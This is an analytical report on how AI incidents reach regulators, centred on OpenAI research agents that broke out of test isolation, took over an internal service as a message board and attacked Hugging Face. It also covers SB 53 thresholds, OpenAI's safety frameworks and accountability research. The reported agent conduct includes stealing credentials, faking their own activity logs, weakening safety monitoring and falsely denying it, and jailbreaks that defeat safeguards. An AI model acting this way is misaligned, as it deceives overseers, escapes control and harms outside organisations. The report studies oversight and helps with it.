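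Attorneys general in other states had no such agreement and had to ask. In August a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI to demand transparency. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the research model as one that OpenAI had "released", although OpenAI says it was never meant for public use. This may only be loose wording, but a state with a proper account of the incident would have been less likely to use it. Alabama, a member of the coalition, followed up with a subpoena on 24 August, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

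California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) did not learn of the break-in through a mandatory report. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told legislators on 10 August that the recent incidents had come to light through voluntary public disclosure, according to the CalMatters transcript. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether OES had received any reports through its portal, Snow did not say yes or no, but replied that OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents. He also said that OES had since briefed developers on their reporting duties and was still writing its procedures for responding to extreme cases.

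OES might have learned about the research model from OpenAI's confidential summaries of the risks of internal use, but a company has to summarise only the assessments it makes. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 largely applies to models deployed externally. OpenAI may therefore have had no assessment of this model to summarise.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) heard about the attack on Hugging Face before OpenAI noticed it, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg in July it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but that statement doesn't establish who heard what on which day. By 10 August, OpenAI had begun sharing lessons about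 safe testing with the US and UK government testing institutes. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI but had little success.

Federal officials had a particular reason to want to know sooner. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over one of its internal services. By 8 July, the administration had reportedly approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6. Nothing public shows whether the officials who approved the launch knew about the takeover.

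The public learned about the incident in stages. OpenAI announced the attack in July, and its staff described the agents' message board at a security conference in early August. The report of 26 August included the advice not to stop the evaluation.

### Why California saw nothing to report

Snow said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold, but gave the legislators no legal reasoning. Most of the reasoning can be inferred from the law. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require an actual death, injury or catastrophe. The agents stole credentials and copied private code, but nobody has reported an injury or anything close to $1 billion in damage.

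The fourth kind, deception by a model, is harder to rule out. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through the parts of its definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found it unclear whether the law covered the break-in. Evidence that came out later strengthens the case that it did.

1. **The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.** When Arnold and Llerena wrote, outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August METR and Redwood found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local.
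2. **It must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".** KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower than that. The evaluation was designed to elicit hacking on set tasks, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. The agents' first messages came during training runs, which were not evaluations at all.
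3. **It must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".** Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest part to satisfy, because a theft that injured nobody is a long way from one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. However, the clause asks what an incident shows about future risk, and OpenAI itself called this one a "warning shot".

OES's reading is defensible, especially on the third part, but it isn't the only reasonable one. Snow presented it 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, though OES may have had private information from the company. At the same hearing, OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said he couldn't yet give a legal classification because the investigation wasn't finished. OES's spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company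 reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why the deception clause didn't apply.

The state might not have learned much from a formal report anyway, because the law requires so little detail. Bauer-Kahan thought OpenAI's voluntary post-mortem would probably be more helpful.

### Wiener, the governor and the vetoed bill

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but didn't consider the work finished. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident, citing its "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Newsom's office replied that the governor had since signed SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

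Wiener was defending his own bill while running for Congress, and his claim is hard to test. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, which could easily have missed a problem that grew from a first message to an attack in two months. An audit would have had a better chance of catching the underlying weakness. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. An auditor checking how it supervised its most dangerous tests could have found that gap before any agent exploited it.

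### A finding that stayed inside, and a danger nobody had recognised

OpenAI's staff failed to pass on what they had seen. A team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders linked an alert to agents that were using the internal service as a message board. Yet OpenAI says the message board's existence and significance were "not apparent" to the leaders who dealt with the outage on 5 July. Information that hadn't reached the right people within the company had little chance of reaching a regulator. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

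A duty to report such sightings could have helped. The table shows when a report on each event would have been due under California's 15-day deadline and the 72-hour deadline that New York will apply from January 2027, if the event had counted as a reportable incident.

| Event that starts the deadline | Due within 15 days | Due within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see messages and internet access, around 26 May | 10 June | 29 May |
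| Responders investigate the alert, 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
| Responders find the takeover of the internal service, 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |
| OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face, 20 July | 4 August | 23 July |

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Under either state's deadline, a report of the May sighting would have been due at least a month before that. A report of the 5 July takeover would have been due three days before the attack under New York's deadline, but nine days after it under California's. A report of the break-in itself would have been due only after OpenAI had told the public. OES could not have ordered OpenAI to stop, but it could have asked why the company thought it was safe to resume.

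OpenAI also failed to recognise the danger. The closest thing to a review conclusion in its account is the advice on 27 June that staff didn't need to stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company again believed it had fixed the problem after the July repairs. A rule requiring OpenAI to send those conclusions to the SSC, OES and the FBI would have reassured all three, because a company can't pass on a concern it doesn't have.

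An outsider could have caught the mistake only by seeing the evidence and interpreting it differently. Suppose OpenAI had written to the SSC in June that agents which should have been isolated were exchanging messages, that some had reached the internet, and that staff saw no need to stop. A careful reader would probably have questioned the staff's judgment. This is a good reason to require companies to describe what happened as well as how they judged it, or to have evaluators inside the company who can see the evidence.

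OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs, and it found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic notified the three organisations after finding the cases, which it had not known about before the search.

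OpenAI's main remedy is better detection. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used the incident to improve how its monitors detect this kind of behaviour. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June, who let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it, would have had to justify that decision.

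### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

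The government therefore heard between two and four months after the breach, while Hugging Face heard within a week of the end of the attack on it. The length of the delay doesn't show what caused it. OpenAI may have found the breach only when it searched old records, which would mean it had failed to detect what its agent was doing. Or employees may have known in June or July but not passed on a finding that the government needed.

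A victim that hasn't noticed an intruder depends on the developer to tell it. Hugging Face had detected its attacker and could start protecting itself before OpenAI contacted it. SB 53 would not have solved this problem for Australia, because it doesn't provide for OES to share incident reports with foreign governments, and a breach with minor effects would probably fall below its reporting threshold anyway.

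### What OpenAI published, and what it asked for

By 16 October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The public therefore learned about many of them months late. By mid-November the number was 27, still far below the total that Bonta alleged in his lawsuit. Publication was voluntary, and OpenAI wasn't always the first to report a case. Reuters linked its agents to the hijacking of a German website in May before the company had disclosed the case, according to Mission Local.

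Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October may come closer to meeting SB 53's deception clause than the Hugging Face attack did. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The law would still require a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Because incident reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI sent one to OES.

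In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, OpenAI had already asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) lists the changes OpenAI wanted. The law would cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. Developers would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls. OpenAI defined a serious incident as behaviour that could get a model past another organisation's security and put that organisation's confidential information at risk.

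That definition fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it fits the earlier warning signs less well because the takeover OpenAI discovered on 5 July affected OpenAI's own systems. An agent that vandalised a public website without reading anything confidential might also fall outside it. The changes Constantin lists are mainly duties to monitor and secure models. Extending SB 53 to models in training might also extend its reporting duties to them, but legislators would have to make that clear and lower the threshold for reporting.

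California had not adopted OpenAI's amendments by early December. The recommendations Newsom's office published in November would require companies to report more kinds of incident. If legislators adopt the recommendations, they will have to decide whether a company must report an agent that escapes its test environment but has not yet reached anyone else's systems.

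## Does being read by outsiders make internal judgment more careful?

Outside readers probably make reviewers more careful if the reviewers know from the start that outsiders will read their work and can't guess what those readers want to hear. The best evidence for this comes from psychology experiments, none of which involved AI developers. Outside readers can also create problems. Drug companies have sent American regulators large numbers of uninformative safety reports, and OpenAI promises less in the framework it wrote for regulators than in its own voluntary policy.

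### When softening a finding pays

Suppose a reviewer is thinking of describing a worrying test result as less serious than it is. Doing so brings a gain, *g*, such as a launch that stays on schedule. Against that, the reviewer expects to lose *p × a × c*, where:

- *p* is the chance that an outside recipient can tell
- *a* is the chance that a recipient who can tell will act
- *c* is the cost to the reviewer if that happens.

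This example uses *g* = 10, *a* = 0.3 and *c* = 200. The numbers are in arbitrary units and don't describe any real company.

| Chance the recipient can tell | Expected loss | Does softening pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.3 × 200 = 6 | Yes, because 6 is less than 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.3 × 200 = 24 | No, because 24 is more than 10 |

The reviewer breaks even when the recipient has about a 17% chance of noticing (10 ÷ 60).

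Because the three factors multiply, one very low factor can cancel out the other two. If a regulator gets a two-paragraph summary and has only a 2% chance of noticing that a conclusion was softened, the penalty for the reviewer would have to rise from 200 to almost 1,700 before softening stopped being worthwhile. Larger fines are therefore a poor substitute for better information. A recipient who sees everything but never acts also deters nobody. The two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally requested suggest that its chance of acting is well above zero. AstraZeneca's monitoring board could tell that the company's vaccine figure was out of date because it had seen newer data.

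Softening a finding can save a developer a lot of money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, an expense a developer could avoid if its review concluded that a model didn't need such a safeguard.

Outside assessors who work inside a company mainly raise the chance that someone can tell whether its internal judgment was careful. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors cover discussions with employees, so an assessor might hear about a doubt that was left out of a report. The protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could reduce an assessor's temptation to go easy on the company.

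The illustration leaves out a lot, most importantly professional conscience, which would lead many reviewers to report a finding honestly even if nobody outside read it. It also treats the reviewer and the company as one, although the company would pay any fine, while the reviewer might gain the managers' approval. And it assumes the reviewer knows the truth. The responders who advised OpenAI in June that it didn't need to stop its hacking evaluation seem to have believed what they said, and the threat of punishment can't deter an honest mistake. To catch such mistakes, the company needs reviewers who think harder about whether they might be wrong.

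### What the accountability experiments found

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to someone. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed its effects on a wide range of judgments and choices and found that it can reduce people's biases or amplify them. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. In other situations they tend to conform or to defend themselves.

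In one of the experiments behind that conclusion, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989, *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*) asked 325 participants about capital punishment, affirmative action, university tuition and a nuclear weapons freeze. They told one group that its answers would be anonymous, and three others to expect a recorded discussion in which they would defend their opinions to another participant. One of these three groups knew nothing about that person's politics, one expected a liberal and one expected a conservative. Some people in each group wrote down their thoughts before committing to an opinion, and others afterwards.

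The researchers then scored how complex the written thoughts were. Someone who simply called capital punishment barbaric got the lowest score. Someone who weighed the horror of some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored higher, and the score rose again if they explained when one concern should outweigh the other. The results supported all three of the researchers' predictions:

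| Situation | Typical response |
|---|---|
| The participant knows the audience's views and hasn't yet committed to an opinion | Moves towards the audience's opinion |
| The participant doesn't know the audience's views and hasn't yet committed | Thinks in a more complex, self-critical way |
| The participant has already committed | Spends most of the effort on justifying that opinion |

There is no correct answer on capital punishment to check against, so more complex thinking about it can't be shown to be more accurate. But the paper also describes earlier experiments that came closer to measuring accuracy. In these, people who expected to justify their views were more willing to revise a first impression when later evidence contradicted it, and less overconfident when they predicted how other people would behave.

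In the 1989 experiment, everyone who expected a discussion knew about it before giving an opinion, but some wrote down their thoughts before committing themselves and others did so afterwards. An outside recipient can therefore improve a safety review even if they read it after the company decides, as long as the reviewers know that the recipient will read it and write out their reasoning before they settle on an answer. Anthropic's board and trust normally see a Risk Report after the chief executive has approved it, but its drafters know from the beginning that the board and trust will see it. Staff who write a document after the company has chosen to release a model are more likely to defend that choice.

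A developer could apply this with little effort. In the biological weapons example, the company could have asked each of the seven reviewers to write down a judgment and the reasons for it before the group met, and kept all seven statements for outside recipients. The two who wanted another month of testing would then have explained why before they knew they were in the minority.

### Audiences whose wishes are obvious

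It is harder to give reviewers an audience whose views they can't predict. Staff at an AI company usually know whether the chief executive wants to release a model, and they can often guess what a campaign group or a sympathetic official would like to read.

*Do the Right Thing* describes a test of accountability in which account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability sometimes encouraged them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. The effect may be stronger in advertising than among scientists, because advertising is partly about pleasing clients, but safety reviewers also have managers to please.

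Answering to a sceptical board can also backfire. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which people in charge of a failing policy were most likely to commit more resources to it when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board of directors. At an AI company, an executive who had already defended a model's safeguards to the board might find it harder to admit that they weren't working. Directors could reduce that risk by making clear that they will treat an early correction as good work.

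In an interview published by Government Executive in 2017, Tetlock said that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" of accountability improve judgment. People must respect the audience, be unsure of its views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have said or done before. A yearly report to an office that rarely replies would probably not meet these conditions. A discussion with METR's researchers during a review might, because they understand the subject and Anthropic can't be sure what they will conclude.

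### More careful, or only more cautious

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter by Tetlock and Mellers on intelligence agencies, distinguishes two ways of judging an analyst. An agency can check whether the analyst followed a sound process or whether the analyst turned out to be right.

The laws on frontier AI mostly require checks on process. Illinois's auditors, for instance, will examine whether a company followed its own framework. Checking the process is fairer to reviewers than blaming them for events they couldn't have foreseen. But Tetlock and Mellers warn that the process can become a ritual or a facade, with people spending their effort on looking rigorous. An AI company could produce hundreds of pages of tests and sign-offs without anyone asking whether the tests measured the right thing.

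It is hard to check whether reviewers were right when the disaster they fear is rare, or when their warning helped prevent it. If a reviewer warns that a model could help build a weapon, and the company adds a filter that prevents this, someone looking back might call the warning alarmist because nothing happened. Smaller predictions are easier to score. Reviewers could estimate how long an outside team would need to defeat a safeguard, and the company could compare that estimate with the actual result.

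Tetlock and Mellers also raise the possibility that more accountability only changes which mistakes analysts make. Suppose that two reviewers, about equally good at telling dangerous models from safe ones, each assess the same 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. These numbers are also invented:

| | Dangerous models flagged, out of 20 | Safe models flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with no outside readers | 12 | 8 |
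| Warier reviewer who fears criticism | 16 | 20 |

The warier reviewer catches four more dangerous models and raises 12 more false alarms. That is better overall if missing a dangerous model is more than three times as bad as delaying a safe one, which it may well be. But the warier reviewer is no better at telling dangerous models from safe ones, and someone has to deal with the extra false alarms.

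### The FDA's flood of safety reports

Drug regulators have had a serious problem with false alarms. FDA staff examined the urgent safety reports that sponsors of cancer drug trials had sent to the agency's oncology office and found that only 14% were informative, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*. Jarow, the FDA official, said that companies "pull the fire alarm" too often.

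FDA staff published the audit in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, which notes that the agency had issued a new rule in September 2010. Sponsors had therefore had clearer instructions for some time but were still sending too many reports. Each uninformative report can also waste the time of doctors at dozens of hospitals.

Those doctors cause some of the trouble. Byatt, Mileham and colleagues explain in *Assessing an ASCO Decision Aid for Improving the Accuracy and Attribution* that investigators often wrongly classify a medical problem as serious or blame it on the experimental drug. A sponsor breaks the law if it fails to report a real danger but loses very little by filing an extra report, so it has good reason to pass on the doubtful cases. RAPS reported at the time that FDA staff had asked sponsors to identify and fix the causes of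 over-reporting.

The audit covered one office, and cancer patients have many medical problems unrelated to the drug they are testing, so the share of useful reports may be higher elsewhere. It also measured how useful the reports were, not whether writing them had made sponsors more careful.

Too many reports could still undo the benefit of having an outside recipient. In the illustration above, softening a finding isn't worth the risk when the recipient has a 40% chance of noticing. If the recipient can read only a quarter of the reports properly, that chance falls to 10% and softening is worth the risk again.

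AI regulators are unlikely to have this problem with review conclusions, because each company reviews only a few major models a year. They are more likely to have it with incident reports. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and a law requiring every developer to report each such incident separately could soon overwhelm a small office. Companies could instead report the most serious incidents at once and list the others in a regular summary, which would still let officials notice a pattern.

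### OpenAI's two frameworks

When a regulator can punish a company for breaking a written promise, the company has a reason to promise less. One way to look for this effect is to compare OpenAI's two safety frameworks, since one is the company's own policy and the other exists to satisfy the law.

OpenAI wrote the current *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, before California passed SB 53. It published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The newer document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it needs under the European code of practice.

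| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's approach to the most severe risks | "Baseline legal requirements" |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | The same weapons plus nuclear and radiological ones, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |
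| Models used only in-house | Covers major new agents | Covers them "in some cases", for the risk that they get around oversight |
| Model reaches the top danger level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit duty to halt development |
| Testing by outsiders | OpenAI "will" arrange it if it thinks a model warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |

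The most telling difference is that OpenAI dropped the older document's order to stop development. It kept that document's definition of the top level for cyberattacks almost word for word, changing the name from "Critical" to "Tier 3". In the newer framework, OpenAI does say it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but the company decides what is acceptable.

OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach, including "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". The newer document applies the relevant parts of the framework to particular legal duties. On this account, the two documents serve different purposes, and OpenAI hasn't withdrawn anything.

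Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework watered down and doubts OpenAI's commitment to whatever it left out. The coalition points out that SB 53's penalties for breaking a framework apply only to the newer one. If OpenAI kept developing a Critical model without specifying safeguards, it would break the older policy but probably not that part of SB 53. The attorney general might still argue that OpenAI had misled the public by advertising a policy it didn't follow.

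The coalition is right about the duty to halt, but the newer framework isn't "watered-down" in every respect. It covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, partly because the law requires it to. The contrast over outside testing is also weaker than it looks, because the older promise applies only when OpenAI thinks testing is warranted and feasible.

The comparison is decent evidence that companies write more guardedly for regulators. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the newer framework, and a lawyer would normally advise against volunteering a duty to stop work. But nobody outside OpenAI has seen the drafts or knows why it left the duty out. A framework is also a set of promises about future conduct, so it doesn't follow that reviewers become more guarded when they describe what they have found.

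OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is some evidence that developers don't always leave embarrassing results out of what they publish. Its section on cyber safeguards is a public summary of an internal report. The summary omits details that could help attackers but includes plenty of embarrassing results. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a safeguard on every one of a set of forbidden requests, and found six that worked completely. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. Given up to 200 tries at each request, the jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a test set. OpenAI published these results along with its judgment that the six jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release, so readers could decide whether they agreed.

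The greater danger may be that a company avoids creating the finding at all. SB 53 could encourage this because it requires summaries only of assessments the company has made.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

That system card also started an argument about whether OpenAI had broken California law. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but the model had passed the warning level on all three of its main tests, and OpenAI couldn't rule out the possibility.

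The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI, at that level, to have strong safeguards against misalignment for a model that many employees will use. OpenAI did not claim to have them. It had been monitoring its in-house models for five months, but only after they had acted, and it wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a report on the risks of internal use.

OpenAI held that the rule didn't apply. It wrote in the card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do that.

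*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The group argued that OpenAI couldn't prove its model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped the global rankings for completing tasks alone. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, didn't think the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, that the model had gone through its full process, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding on autonomy.

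OpenAI's framework mentions long-range autonomy when describing the danger from a model with High cyber ability, but not when listing the safeguards that such a model requires. OpenAI can reasonably argue that the safeguards exist to address that danger, and its critics can reasonably reply that readers should be able to rely on the list. An outside commentary from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. It appeared ten months before anyone had a stake in the argument, but it doesn't settle whether a model must also be autonomous to trigger them.

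OpenAI's case is weaker on the evidence than on the wording. It treated the model's cyber ability as dangerous because it couldn't rule that out, but treated its autonomy as safe because it had no evidence of danger, while admitting that it had no robust tests for autonomy and was relying on substitutes. The same card reports that CAISI had seen the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. That result should make a reviewer less sure about autonomy, though it is far short of running an entire attack without direction.

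California doesn't appear to have publicly settled the matter. The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

The episode shows that outsiders can contest a safety judgment when they have both the rule and the reasoning. OpenAI itself pointed out the problem with its wording the day it published the card, before the Midas Project complained. It may have done so partly because it knew critics would compare the card with the framework. But the prospect of criticism doesn't seem to have changed the decision. OpenAI released the model and promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. In the illustration's terms, readers were very likely to notice the problem, but OpenAI may have expected little to happen if they did.

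Outsiders have since used the framework in the same way. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that the in-house model involved seemed to have reached the Critical level. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed that and whether it would have suitable safeguards before going further. In September, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI had since rated Astra Critical without publishing the update, so it was working out the safeguards as it went along.

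None of these critics could have made their arguments from the newer framework alone, because it contains neither the duty to halt nor the disputed rule on misalignment. A company could avoid such arguments by publishing vaguer commitments. To its credit, OpenAI has kept the older document public.

### Employees and the press

The public learned some of the most important recent information about internal safety judgments from journalists. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest in-house models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to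 stop.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model in-house doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The story describes employees' fears and doesn't establish what either company's formal review had concluded about any particular model. "Many" could mean a small share of two large workforces, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than others do. But the public learned from it that staff disagreed about whether to continue, and no official channel is sure to pass on that kind of dissent.

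The press is an unreliable substitute for those channels. It depends on an employee willing to take a risk, and a reporter usually can't check a technical claim about a secret model. Regulators who learn of a problem this way get no documents and have to ask the company for them.

Employees may do more good by reading safety reviews than by telling outsiders about them. OpenAI's older framework lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with limits for very sensitive information. Anthropic gives its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 people. These colleagues understand the subject, and they disagree with one another enough that a reviewer can't easily write to please them all. They are therefore more like the audience in Tetlock's experiments than most officials are, although they work for the company and may own shares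 in it. If executives responded to leaks by showing reviews to fewer employees, the reviewers would lose some of their best critics.
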